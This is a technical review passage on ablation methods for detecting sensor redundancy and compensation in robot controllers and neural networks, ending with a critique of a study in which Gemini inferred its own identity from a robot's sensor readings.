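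Agents trained without touch learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward than agents that had touch in training and lost it for the test, even though both groups had the same working inputs when tested. This complicates the two explanations that the result for touch suggests on its own, that the agents had no use for touch or that vision covered for it. The gap between the two groups was larger for vision, where agents trained with all their sensors and tested blind did much better than agents that had been blind throughout.

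These comparisons use reward, which an agent also earns for getting part of the way, so they do not show that the blinded agents found the end of the cable. Behaviour may also change when reward does not, since Pecyna and colleagues note that the effect of withholding touch is more visible in their other measures.

### How a sensor can help after it is gone

Pecyna and colleagues suggest that training with touch may help the agent learn to use its other inputs, including information about position, because touch gives a more certain reading of the cable's angle. After training, the agent can manage with position alone. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and several others fit the same results.

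The agents may have had different experiences during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the situations its own actions lead to. An agent that can see reaches the far end of the cable early in training and can practise there with all its inputs, while a blind agent that stops halfway gets little experience of the end. An experimenter could test this explanation by training blind agents on the recorded attempts of sighted agents.

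Touch could also help during training by improving the critic, a second network that learns to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. The learning method uses those estimates to improve the network that moves the gripper, and only that network is needed once training ends. If touch made the critic's estimates more accurate, the gripper's movements would improve even if the network controlling them barely used touch. Giving touch to the critic alone would help distinguish this explanation from the one in the paper.

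The agents may also have learned during training to act without vision. The gripper or the cable itself sometimes hid the stretch ahead from the camera, and one of the visual inputs indicated when this had happened. Pecyna and colleagues don't state what the network received in place of a withheld input. If the replacement resembled the readings from a hidden cable, the blinded agents had already received similar input during training.

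Agents without touch might also catch up if they trained for longer than the 50,000 steps in the study, but an experiment on a real robot makes it less likely that extra time is always enough. In *VE2VF*, Kowalski, Li and Lee (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a peg, a network plug and a gear. An arm that learned for 50 minutes without cameras, using only position, velocity and force, inserted the peg in 7 of 10 attempts, the plug in 6 and the gear in 9. Training for up to 75 minutes brought no improvement.

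They then trained an arm with cameras for 40 minutes and used it as a teacher. In another 10 minutes, a new "student" network without camera input learned to match the teacher's actions and its estimates of future reward. The student succeeded in all 30 attempts. Because it was a new network, the experiment did not test removing a sensor after training. But the student had the same sensors as the arm that learned alone, so those sensors carried enough information, and the arm that learned alone lacked a good way to learn. The experiment does not show which part of the teacher's help mattered.

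### Agents that end up worse than if they had never had the sensor

Depth cameras have produced the opposite pattern. *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* reports removal both before and after training for simulated arms that pick up or stack cubes, with eight training runs per condition. The researchers compared three image encoders, the parts of the network that process the camera picture. ResNet-18 learned from scratch, DINOv2 had prior training on ordinary pictures, and MoGe-2 had further training in judging three-dimensional shape.

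To remove depth after training, they replaced the depth image with either a blank one, in which every point was at the same typical distance, or one from another scene. The arms with depth had trained on complete depth images with realistic noise. The success rates below are calculated from the baselines and differences in the paper, and are rounded.

| Task and encoder | Never had depth | Trained and tested with depth | Depth blanked for the test | Depth from another scene |
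|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, ResNet-18 | 48% | 58% | 17% | 50% |
| Pick up, DINOv2 | 76% | 86% | 51% | 56% |
| Pick up, MoGe-2 | 69% | 79% | 27% | 46% |
| Stack, ResNet-18 | 44% | 63% | 16% | 49% |

In the picking task, having depth from the start improved performance by about 10 points, but blanking it after training reduced performance by 35 to 52 points. An experimenter who ran only the test after training would greatly overestimate how much the task depends on depth.

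The paper attributes roughly three-quarters of the loss from blanking to the unfamiliar image, because the gap between the blanked arms and arms that never had depth makes up that share of the loss. This assumes that an arm deprived of depth would otherwise do as well as one that never had it. That seems about right for ResNet-18, since its arms stayed close to that level when given a realistic depth image from the wrong scene. The arms with the other two encoders still fell 20 and 23 points short. They may have learned to neglect information in the ordinary image that an arm without depth would have learned to use, and the wrong depth image may also have misdirected them. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

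Touch gives a similar result in one simulated task. In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that lifted a can in 88 per cent of attempts, but in none when they removed its touch input for the test. A controller built on the same base model and trained on the same demonstrations, but without touch, succeeded in 25 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the touch-equipped controller also had extra training objectives. *TacInno* also reports that the performance of some other controllers with touch sensors hardly changed when they lost their touch input.

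In the depth study, arms that gained from having depth in training usually also depended on it in the test. Of 69 sets of training conditions with depth, 17 gave a statistically significant improvement over never having had it. Blanking depth lowered performance by less than 10 points in only 2 of those 17. Blanking exaggerates dependence, so more arms may have gained without depending on depth, but nothing in these results resembles the lasting benefit that touch gave the cable-following agents.

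The way the agents learned may explain the difference. The depth and can-lifting controllers learned by copying recorded demonstrations. An arm without depth learns from the same successful movements as an arm with it, so a sensor cannot lead the learner to situations it would otherwise miss. The cable-following gripper and the inserting arm learned largely from their own attempts, so a sensor can change which situations they encounter. This is only weak evidence for the explanation based on experience, because the studies also differ in their tasks, sensors and replacement values. A stronger test would train the same robot on the same task by both methods and, for each method, compare removing the same sensor before training with removing it afterwards.

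## Why must sensors be removed in combination?

Suppose that either of two senses is enough for a task. If an experimenter removes one at a time, the agent's score stays the same because the other sense still works. Judging by these tests alone, the agent uses neither sense. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller explains it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same time. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so someone who considered removing only one rock at a time would conclude that neither broke it.

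In preemption, a related case, one cause produces the effect before another can. For example, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's may break it before Billy's arrives, but his would have broken it if she had missed.

One sensor can compensate for another either by contributing all the time or by acting only when the other fails. Consider a gripper that lifts a cup once its evidence of a firm grip reaches 1, where the camera and the touch pads each supply 1. Both senses contribute on every attempt, for a total of 2, but either is enough alone. A second gripper uses its touch pads only when the camera image is missing. The two grippers lift the same number of cups whichever sensors the experimenter removes. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to check inside the controller whether the touch reading has any influence while the camera is on.

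Complete masking of this kind may be uncommon. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination. Causes inside a network usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect. But partial masking is enough to mislead researchers, because they often count a part as relevant only if its effect exceeds some threshold. The resulting errors are systematic, since they affect whatever the network stores in more than one place.

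Mueller recommends adding the reverse test, which switches on a part that was inactive. For sensors, this means removing every channel, then restoring one at a time. If the camera alone brings the gripper's performance back, the camera is sufficient, even though removing it from the complete set changed nothing.

### Self-repair inside a network

Researchers found preemption in language models when they removed parts of a model and later parts changed their output in response. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which adds numbers to a running total. The model uses the final total to score every possible next word. Because the layers' contributions are summed, a researcher can calculate how much each layer directly adds to the score of the right answer.

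In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each layer of a language model contributed directly to the score of its answer. The model had 7 billion parameters, and they tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the answer's score fell. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since later layers also depend on that output. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. For example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

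The model's weights stayed the same. Later layers produced different outputs because they received different inputs. The model was also trained without dropout, a method that prepares a network to work with missing parts by switching off random parts during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, from several families of models running on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the expected drop in the right word's score that does not occur. If a head adds 0.5 to that score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in all the families. It was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, though it sometimes exceeded the expected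 drop, so that the right word scored higher without the head.

Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation, the step in which the model divides its running total by the total's overall size before scoring the words. Suppose the contributions to the right answer add up to 4 and everything unrelated to it amounts to 3. The overall size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the answer's normalised score is 4/5 = 0.80. Removing a head that contributed 1 leaves 3 for the answer. Dividing by the old size would give 0.60, but the overall size has also shrunk, to √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, so the score is 0.71. This recovers more than half of the loss, although no other part of the network has done anything differently. How often the overall size shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, on the words where it contributed most, the size shrank 91 per cent of the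 time with output taken from other text and every time with zeros.

Some apparent repair may also be part of a network's normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, layers routinely cancel part of what the previous layer added, even when nothing has been removed. They cancel more when the previous layer adds more. If one layer adds 10 and the next cancels a fifth of it, removing the first layer lowers the total by only 8. The loss is smaller than the first layer's direct contribution, even though the next layer has not taken over any of its function.

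These experiments all removed internal parts of language models, so they are indirect evidence about robots that lose a sensor. But many robot controllers use the same kind of network, and losing a camera changes the input to every later layer. If performance then drops only slightly, the reason could be a backup that uses touch, or merely a change of scale. McGrath and colleagues similarly could not tell whether the later layer supplied the missing information or only restored the answer's score, and they suggested removing several parts at once to find out.

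### The interaction term

If touch substitutes for the camera, removing both should do far more damage than the two single removals suggest. The interaction term measures this. For channels A and B, it is:

*interaction = score with all channels − score without A − score without B + score without both*

If the term is zero, the loss from removing both channels equals the sum of the separate losses. If it is negative, the loss is larger than that sum, so A and B substitute for each other. If it is positive, the loss is smaller than that sum, which means that each channel contributes more when the other is present, so they complement each other.

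The three controllers that lower the gripper's hand 10 centimetres show how much removing sensors in combination adds. Suppose each makes 100 attempts, a removed channel reads 0, and any error in the distance makes the gripper miss the cup.

| Controller | Both channels | No camera | No joint angles | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two distances | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +100 |
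| Uses the joint angles only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the camera, or the joint angles if there is no image | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |

The term differs among the three controllers, although the two signals are equally redundant for each. The averaging controller has a positive term because it fails unless both channels work. The term is negative only for the controller that switches between channels, which is also the only one that compensates.

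A negative interaction term can also come from a ceiling on the score. Suppose a gripper lifts 40 cups out of 100 with neither sense, 80 with either one alone, and 100 with both. The interaction term is 100 − 80 − 80 + 40 = −20. Each sense alone adds 40 cups, but the two together can add at most 60 because there are only 100 cups. Repeating the test with cups that are harder to lift would show whether the senses substitute for each other.

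### Touch, vision and kinematics in the cable task

Pecyna and colleagues trained agents for the simulated gripper that followed a cable, using every combination of one or more of touch, vision and kinematics, which gives enough data for a calculation. The figures are the agents' success rates in per cent.

| Pair | All three channels | Without the first | Without the second | Without both | Interaction |
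|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch and vision | 92 | 89 | 16 | 11 | −2 |
| Kinematics and vision | 92 | 77 | 16 | 12 | +11 |
| Touch and kinematics | 92 | 89 | 77 | 77 | +3 |

At face value, touch and vision substitute slightly for each other, while kinematics complements both. But each term is calculated from four measured rates, so it includes the chance error of all four. If the 100 attempts behind each rate were independent, the standard error of each term would be about 6 or 7 points, compared with about 4 for the loss from removing touch alone. The terms of −2 and +3 could therefore easily be noise, and even +11 is only about one and a half times its standard error. Pecyna and colleagues describe touch as partly redundant with vision, and the success rates are compatible with that description but provide little evidence for it.

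The larger term at least has a plausible cause. Without vision, the agents rarely find the end of the cable, whatever else they sense, so knowing the gripper's position adds only 4 points when they have touch alone, compared with 15 when they have both vision and touch.

Some independent evidence also suggests that touch and kinematics work together. In a further test, Pecyna and colleagues made the touch readings less accurate when the gripper's hold was loose. The agents could benefit from moderately noisy touch only if they also had kinematics. Kinematics includes how far the gripper has closed, which indicates how much to trust the touch reading.

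These rates come from separately trained agents, so they do not measure compensation. To measure it, an experimenter would remove inputs from the agents already trained with all three and calculate the same term from the results. Pecyna and colleagues removed inputs from those agents only one at a time, so the score with both inputs removed is missing.

### Shapley values

A channel's value depends on which others are present. Touch adds 12 points on its own, assuming an agent with no sensors scores 0. It adds 5 points to kinematics, 3 to vision and kinematics together, and nothing to vision alone. The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members, reduces these figures to one number. To calculate it for sensors, the experimenter lists every order in which the channels could be added, notes how much each one raises the score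 when added, and averages over the orders.

With three channels there are six orders. The table assumes that an agent with no input would score 0.

| Order of adding | Touch adds | Kinematics adds | Vision adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch, kinematics, vision | 12 | 4 | 76 |
| Touch, vision, kinematics | 12 | 15 | 65 |
| Kinematics, touch, vision | 5 | 11 | 76 |
| Kinematics, vision, touch | 3 | 11 | 78 |
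| Vision, touch, kinematics | 0 | 15 | 77 |
| Vision, kinematics, touch | 3 | 12 | 77 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **5.8** | **11.3** | **74.8** |

The three values add up to 92, the score with all channels. This property helps make the method attractive, as do two others. A channel that never changes the score gets zero, and channels interchangeable in every combination get equal values.

The starting score of 0 is an assumption, because Pecyna and colleagues did not train an agent without any input. Such an agent might well succeed sometimes. The simulated cables were chains of 30 to 60 particles, and holding any of the last 10 counted as success, so an agent that always slid about the same distance would reach the end of some cables. Agents with only kinematics, which contains no information about the cable, succeeded 11 per cent of the time. If an agent with no input also scored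 11, the Shapley values would fall to 71.2 for vision, 7.7 for kinematics and 2.2 for touch, which is less than half of touch's value with a starting score of 0.

Interaction terms can change even more. Without kinematics, the term for touch and vision is 77 − 77 − 12 plus the score with no input. The term is −12 if that score is 0, which looks like clear substitution, but −1 if the score is 11, which is practically no interaction. For touch and kinematics without vision, the term even changes sign, from −7 to +4. Experimenters therefore have to measure the score with no input instead of assuming it.

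A Shapley value alone also hides compensation. The averaging controller and the switching controller both score 100 with two channels and 0 with none. With one channel, the averaging controller scores 0, so whichever channel is added second gets all the credit. The switching controller already scores 100 with one channel, so the credit goes to whichever is added first. Averaged over both orders, each channel gets 50 in either controller, even though losing one sensor makes the averaging controller fail and doesn't affect the switching controller. The interaction terms, +100 for averaging and −100 for switching, distinguish the two controllers, so an experimenter should report them alongside the Shapley values.

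### Experiments with many lesions

Neuroscientists brought this method to lesion studies. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which uses experiments that disable several parts of a network at once to calculate how much each part contributes and how the parts interact. They applied it to a computer model of a nervous system and to data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a brain.

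Removing one part at a time can mislead, as it did with a small artificial network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Researchers silenced each of its neurons and cut each of its connections, first one at a time and then in many combinations. Silencing one neuron hardly changed the score. Yet the most damaging single connection to cut was the one that fed this neuron's output back to itself. This is puzzling because silencing the neuron also disables that connection, along with ten others.

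The combined lesions suggested that one of the other ten links, which came from an input neuron, tended to lower the score and that the feedback link counteracted it. Cutting the feedback link alone left the harmful link unopposed, while silencing the whole neuron disabled both. The neuron that had seemed unimportant ranked first in the Shapley analysis. Neuroscientists call a similar pattern in animals the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restores behaviour that the first disrupted.

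The same could happen with sensors. A robot might drive badly after losing the gyroscope that corrects its faulty compass, but drive well after losing both. The interaction term would be positive, which normally indicates that two channels complement each other, but here the gyroscope helps only because the compass is faulty. An experimenter who removed only the gyroscope would wrongly conclude that the robot cannot drive well without it.

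In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) varied two channels in a very simple simulated agent and reported redundancy between them. Ye trained a small network to predict four changing signals, one of which the agent's own actions altered. The part of the network that made the predictions also received a copy of each action. In one version, the network also had a proprioceptive trace, a running average of the size of the agent's recent actions. After training, Ye set the copy to zero while the actions continued to affect the signal. The prediction error rose 17.3-fold in the agent with the trace and 23.5-fold in the agent without it.

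Losing the action copy did more damage when the trace was absent, and Ye concludes from this that the trace partly substitutes for the copy. Other results from the same experiment suggest that the overlap is small. Ye also trained a second predictor that never received the action copy. The predictor with the copy had 80.7 per cent less error than the second when the trace was present, and 81.1 per cent less when it was absent. If the trace contained much of the same information as the copy, it should have narrowed this gap considerably, but the gap barely changed. The trace records the size of an action but not its direction, and the latest action makes up only 5 per cent of it.

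The evidence is also thin, because each of the two ratios comes from a single training run. Over five runs of the version with the trace, the error rose 16.6-fold on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A ratio of 23.5 would be unusual for that version, but Ye gives no spread for the version without the trace. The ratio also depends on the replacement value. In other versions, where the agent had settled on one constant action, replacing that action with zero raised the error about 140-fold because zero was so unfamiliar, although knowing the action gave no real advantage in prediction.

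### Shared information and used information

Researchers can also look for redundancy without removing sensors, by measuring how much information their signals share. The basic measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about another. It is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

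*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) divides the information that two sources hold about a target into three kinds. Unique information is available from only one source, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together. If a camera and a touch pad both show whether the gripper is holding a cup, each provides 1 bit and together they still provide 1 bit, all of it redundant. A robot might instead have to turn left when a red light comes with a high tone or a green light with a low tone, and right otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the light nor the tone alone provides any information about which way to turn, but together they provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

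Subtracting the information in each source from the information in both gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the cup and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the light and tone. This calculation has the same form as the interaction term, and its result is synergy minus redundancy. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, point out that a result of zero may therefore mean that there is no redundancy or that equal amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel out. Interaction terms have the same weakness. For example, touch might replace vision when the gripper hides the cable and complement it otherwise, so that the average interaction term is close to zero. Calculating the term separately for hidden and visible cables would reveal this.

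Paclet and Duprat also distinguish redundant elements, which are interchangeable in every situation, from degenerate elements, which produce the same result in some situations and different results in others. Two identical touch sensors on the same spot are redundant. The gripper's camera and joint angles are degenerate because they give the same distance to the cup only while the table stays at the same height. An experimenter who observes the gripper at only one table height cannot tell redundancy from degeneracy, and so has to change the conditions. The difference matters for compensation because a degenerate backup may work in the laboratory and fail elsewhere.

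Mutual information is also symmetric, so it does not show which of two variables affects the other. In a robot, a motor command changes the joint angles, and the joint angles change the next command. Paclet and Duprat describe a remedy that, like ablation, intervenes in the system instead of only observing it. The experimenter adds independent random noise to one element at a time and measures how much of it appears in the output.

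Even a perfect measurement of the information that sensors share would not show what the controller uses. Measurements inside the network come closer. Proca and colleagues measured synergy and redundancy among the neurons of small networks, then removed neurons one after another. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did the most damage, especially in a task that required the network to combine two inputs. Training with dropout increased redundancy and let the networks lose more neurons before they failed. The information measures helped to predict the effects of removal in these networks, but removing neurons was necessary to establish that they did.

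### The number of conditions

A system with *n* channels has 2ⁿ combinations of present and absent channels, so testing them all takes 8 conditions for three channels, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. If the experimenter trains ten new agents for each condition, ten channels require 10,240 training runs. Removing channels after training avoids retraining, but every combination must still be tested. At 100 one-minute attempts per condition, a real robot with ten channels would need about 71 days of continuous operation.

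Removing no more than two of the 10 channels at a time reduces the 1,024 conditions to 56: one with every channel present, 10 with one missing and 45 with two missing. This is enough to calculate an interaction term for every pair while the other channels are working. It doesn't reveal compensation among three channels when any one of them is sufficient, because removing two still changes nothing.

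Another shortcut is to remove channels one after another, each time dropping the one that seems to matter least, but the result can depend on the order. If the camera and touch substitute for each other, whichever goes first looks useless and the other then looks essential. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in language models. It describes an automatic search that removes a model's internal connections step by step and keeps those the model needs for a task. Repeated searches kept different connections, but further tests found no reliable sign that the resulting networks worked differently. A single search therefore finds one sufficient set of parts, and there may be others.

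For larger systems, researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible combinations. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used multi-perturbation analysis to rank the 256 expert modules of a 56-billion-parameter language model by their contribution to arithmetic. They tested the ranking on school mathematics problems, of which the complete model solved about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked modules reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The ranking separated important modules from unimportant ones, but a ranking alone does not show which modules can compensate for the loss of others. Robots usually have far fewer channels. If vision, touch, sound and proprioception each count as one channel, testing every combination takes only 16 conditions.

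## Did the self-recognition robot compensate for its missing sensors?

In *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) connected a wheeled robot with four sensory channels to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that also accepts images. They asked the model to work out from the readings what it was, and they removed the channels one at a time. Three of the four removals changed the model's scores only slightly, and the researchers concluded that the remaining channels had compensated. The paper reports no removal of two or more channels together, so readers can't check that conclusion by calculating an interaction term.

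### What the model received and how it earned its marks

The robot, a Mecabot Pro, has four wheels and can move in any direction. It is 54 centimetres long, 58 wide and 23 high. Gemini received these readings from it:

- Odometry gave the robot's position, orientation and velocity, estimated from the turning of its wheels.
- An inertial sensor gave its acceleration.
- A laser range sensor, or LiDAR, gave the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions.
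- A camera gave a colour image.

After each set of readings, Gemini had to state what kind of individual it was, how large it was, how it was moving and what the image showed. It also received a summary of its earlier answers and updated that summary each time. The prompt described Gemini as "a new existing being" and avoided technical names for the sensors. It included an absurd sample answer, a flying blue whale less than half a metre long, to test whether Gemini would copy it. Gemini never did. Gemini was also not allowed to answer "unknown".

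The robot explored a robotics laboratory for three and a half minutes and produced 657 observations, although the paper's stated sampling rate of one per second would produce only 210. A second instance of Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored every answer from 0 to 5 against a rubric.

With all its sensors, Gemini averaged 3.27 for identity, 3.14 for size, 3.37 for movement and 2.59 for its description of the environment. It first answered that it was a static sensing unit, which scored 0. Later it described itself as a mobile indoor robot that used proximity sensors to avoid obstacles.

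### The removals

Dellibarda Varela (2025), in *Embodied Artificial Cognition*, the master's thesis behind the paper, gives average scores for each sensor removal:

| Channel removed | Identity | Size | Movement | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 3.14 | 3.37 | 2.59 |
| Camera | 1.66 | 3.59 | 3.04 | – |
| Odometry | 3.78 | 3.98 | 3.19 | 2.56 |
| Inertial sensor | 3.59 | 3.99 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
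| Range sensor | 2.84 | 3.96 | 2.78 | 2.64 |

The environment scores provide no evidence of compensation. They assess Gemini's description of the camera image, so the other sensors can have little effect on them, and without the camera there is nothing to score.

Removing the camera halved the identity score. Without it, Gemini often described itself as an inspection drone hovering in place. The other removals changed the score by about half a point at most, and two raised it.

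In a separate test, the researchers withheld the summary of earlier answers. The scores for identity, size and movement then swung between 0 and 5 from one observation to the next, while those for the environment stayed much as before. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that memory is essential to a coherent sense of self. Memory clearly made the answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. When the researchers replaced the summary with a full record of past answers and readings, Gemini repeated its first answer about its identity for more than 600 observations, and in one such test it claimed throughout to be human.

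### The case for compensation

The paper argues that the odometry, range and inertial signals overlap, so Gemini can infer a missing one from those that remain. This is physically plausible, because velocity is the change in position over time and acceleration is the change in velocity over time. A series of camera images can also show how the robot is moving and what is in its way.

Gemini may also be better able to compensate than a controller trained on a fixed set of inputs. Its prompt included a warning that some kinds of data might not arrive and an instruction to concentrate on the rest. A general language model may be able to follow that instruction by reasoning from whatever readings it has, without special training for each missing sensor.

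The paper's statistical analysis gives some evidence that Gemini used the odometry, since position and velocity had significant effects on its performance. If Gemini used these readings and still did well without them, another source must have compensated for their loss. The researchers also repeated the removals with a person driving the robot through the same laboratory, and obtained similar average scores.

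This is a reasonable case for a hypothesis. Each part of it, however, has another explanation that the single removals cannot exclude.

### Marks that need no sensors

Under the rubric, the answer "I am a robot" scores 3 for identity. A program that ignored every sensor and always gave this answer would score 3, compared with Gemini's 3.27 with all its sensors. For size, the rubric lists 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 metres as an example of an answer worth 4, so a program that always gave those figures would score higher than Gemini's 3.14. Removing sensors would not change such a program's scores, so it would appear to compensate perfectly for their loss.

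Gemini was not such a program, since its first answer was wrong and losing the camera clearly hurt its performance. But the example shows that the marks leave little opportunity to see whether the other three channels are useful. An image of a laboratory floor from a low, moving viewpoint may be enough to suggest a robot, and the summary then carries that answer forward. The prompt told Gemini to give the summary the same weight as its current readings.

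The prompt also gives clues by calling Gemini an "autonomous entity" and mentioning a camera attached to the top of its "physical structure". Because the prompt forbids "unknown", Gemini would have to name something even with no sensor readings, and "robot" would be a sensible guess. The researchers would need the score without any readings to know how much of the 3.27 came from the sensors.

The sentence about the camera also makes the study's largest drop harder to interpret. For each removal, Dellibarda Varela deleted the prompt's references to the missing sensor. If the deletions included that sentence, Gemini lost both the camera images and a written clue that it was a machine, and the fall from 3.27 to 1.66 would reflect both losses.

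The size scores also cast doubt on compensation, because they rose after every sensor removal, even the camera's. Compensation can explain why a score holds steady, but not why it improves. The thesis suggests that Gemini estimated its size better when it had less data to interpret. If so, the removed sensors had been a distraction, and the remaining ones didn't need to compensate for them.

It is not even clear that the estimates improved. Without odometry, the size score rose from 3.14 to 3.98, but the average estimates changed as follows:

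| | Length | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual size | 541 mm | 225.5 mm | 581 mm |
| Estimate with all sensors | 240 mm | 340 mm | 340 mm |
| Estimate without odometry | 500 mm | 600 mm | 400 mm |

The length became much more accurate and the width somewhat more so, but the error in height grew from 51 to 166 per cent. The mean of the three errors rose from 49 to 68 per cent, even though the marks rose too. The labels may be wrong, since the prompt puts height first and the thesis lists length first. If the figures are in the prompt's order, the mean error still rises, from 28 to 55 per cent.

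Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call the judge independent because it took no part in producing the answers. But it was the same model as the one it was marking, so it may share that model's misconceptions. The thesis cites research in which another model, GPT-4, agreed with human judges more than 80 per cent of the time, but this does not establish how well Gemini 2.0 Flash applied these rubrics.

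Another problem is that the movement rubric's top two marks reward answers that refer to LiDAR, wheel encoders and other sensor data. Without the range sensor, Gemini has one less source to cite, which could lower its mark even if it understands its movement just as well. Removing that sensor produced the largest fall in the movement score, 0.59 points, and the published averages don't show how much of the fall is due to Gemini having one less source to cite.

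### Gravity mistaken for flight

The paper attributes the drone answers to the loss of visual evidence that the robot was touching the ground. An answer that Dellibarda Varela quotes from the run without a camera suggests a more specific cause. In it, Gemini noted an upward acceleration of 10.2 metres per second squared and inferred a "vertical ascent or significant upward thrust".

An accelerometer at rest on a floor normally registers about 9.8 metres per second squared upwards, because the floor holds it up against gravity. A reading of 10.2 is therefore close to what a robot on the ground should produce. The prompt labelled the figure only as "linear acceleration", and nothing in it indicated that the figure might include gravity. Gemini apparently interpreted the reading as a sign that the robot was taking off.

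This matters for the claim of compensation because the inertial readings seem to have had more influence, and a harmful one, once the camera was gone. The camera's images may have kept Gemini from drawing the wrong conclusion before then. The summary could then have made the error worse, since Gemini wrote in the same answer that the reading "strengthens" an earlier suspicion of flight. Over the run without a camera, the movement score trended down by 0.0016 per observation, or about one point in total.

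Removing the camera and the inertial sensor together would test this explanation. Removing the camera lowered the identity score by 1.61, while removing the inertial sensor raised it by 0.32. If the two effects add up, the score without either would be 3.27 − 1.61 + 0.32 = 1.98. A much higher score would suggest that the inertial readings had misled Gemini when it could not see, like the robot with a faulty compass that drives better after losing a second sensor. A score well below 1.98 would suggest that the inertial readings had partly made up for the missing camera.

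### The structural equation model

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supplement the removals with a structural equation model, a statistical method that fits a proposed network of causes to the correlations in a set of data. It has two equations:

*Y* = Λ*η* + *ε*

*η* = *Bη* + Γ*ξ* + *ζ*

*Y* stands for the four kinds of score, and *ξ* for six inputs: position, orientation, velocity, acceleration, and whether an image and a memory were present. The symbol *η* stands for five quantities between the inputs and the scores that nobody measures directly, such as "movement awareness" and "past–present memory". The numbers in Λ, *B* and Γ are the strengths of the links, and they are fitted so that the model reproduces the observed correlations as closely as possible. The remaining terms, *ε* and *ζ*, are errors.

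Position, velocity and memory had statistically significant effects on past–present memory, which influenced identity and movement. Acceleration had no significant effect. The researchers left the range sensor out of the model, citing "high redundancy and negligible contribution" in preliminary tests.

They explain the result for acceleration by its overlap with other signals. But acceleration would also show no significant effect if Gemini ignored it, and an unused range sensor would also make a "negligible contribution". The model's results for these two channels are therefore consistent with both compensation and neglect. Removing the sensors doesn't settle the matter either. The movement score fell by 0.44 without the inertial sensor and by 0.59 without the range sensor, but by only 0.18 without odometry, the only one of the three channels that is important in the model. If these falls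 are real, Gemini did use the two supposedly negligible channels, and the others did not fully replace them.

The significant effect of position is weaker evidence than it seems. The robot's position changed as the drive went on, and Gemini's identity and movement scores rose early in the drive as its summary improved. Position and scores could therefore be correlated even if Gemini never used the position data. The 657 observations also depend on one another through the summary, so they amount to far fewer than 657 independent tests.

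The model's sample has 657 observations, exactly as many as a single run. If the sample is the full-sensor run, the estimated effect of having a memory rests on just one of them, because in a run with memory switched on, only the first observation lacks a summary.

The model fits the data well by the usual standards, with a comparative fit index of 0.97, where 1 is the best possible value. But networks with different arrows can often fit the same correlations equally well, so a good fit does not show that the arrows point the right way. Dellibarda Varela also tried other versions and chose this one because it fit best. The model is therefore a source of hypotheses about what Gemini used, and the researchers would have to change the inputs to test them.

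### What the robot was doing meanwhile

Conventional mapping and navigation software steered the robot, and Gemini only commented on the readings. Removing a channel from the prompt therefore had no effect on where the robot went or what it sensed next. Even without the range data, Gemini received images from a robot whose navigation equipment still worked. At best, the study could show that Gemini compensates when describing a robot, which is easier than controlling one. Dellibarda Varela lists letting the model navigate as future work.

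The researchers probably recorded one drive and replayed it with different channels deleted, rather than sending the robot out again for each removal. According to the thesis, the experiments differ in how the collected data are processed before they reach Gemini. An answer from the run without a camera is also numbered 291 out of 657, the same total as in the full run. Replay makes the comparison fair because every condition has the same route and obstacles. However, repeated replays show only how much Gemini's answers vary for that drive, not what would happen on other drives.

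It is unclear how much the experiment was repeated. The thesis mentions 141 trials but presents results from only one, which it calls representative. It gives no averages or spread across trials, so readers can't tell whether a difference of half a point is large or small compared with the ordinary variation between runs. The budget lists 19.35 million Gemini tokens for the project. If all 141 trials had 657 calls each, that would be about 209 tokens per call, but the instructions alone run to several hundred words. Most trials may have been much shorter, or the budget may cover only part of the work.

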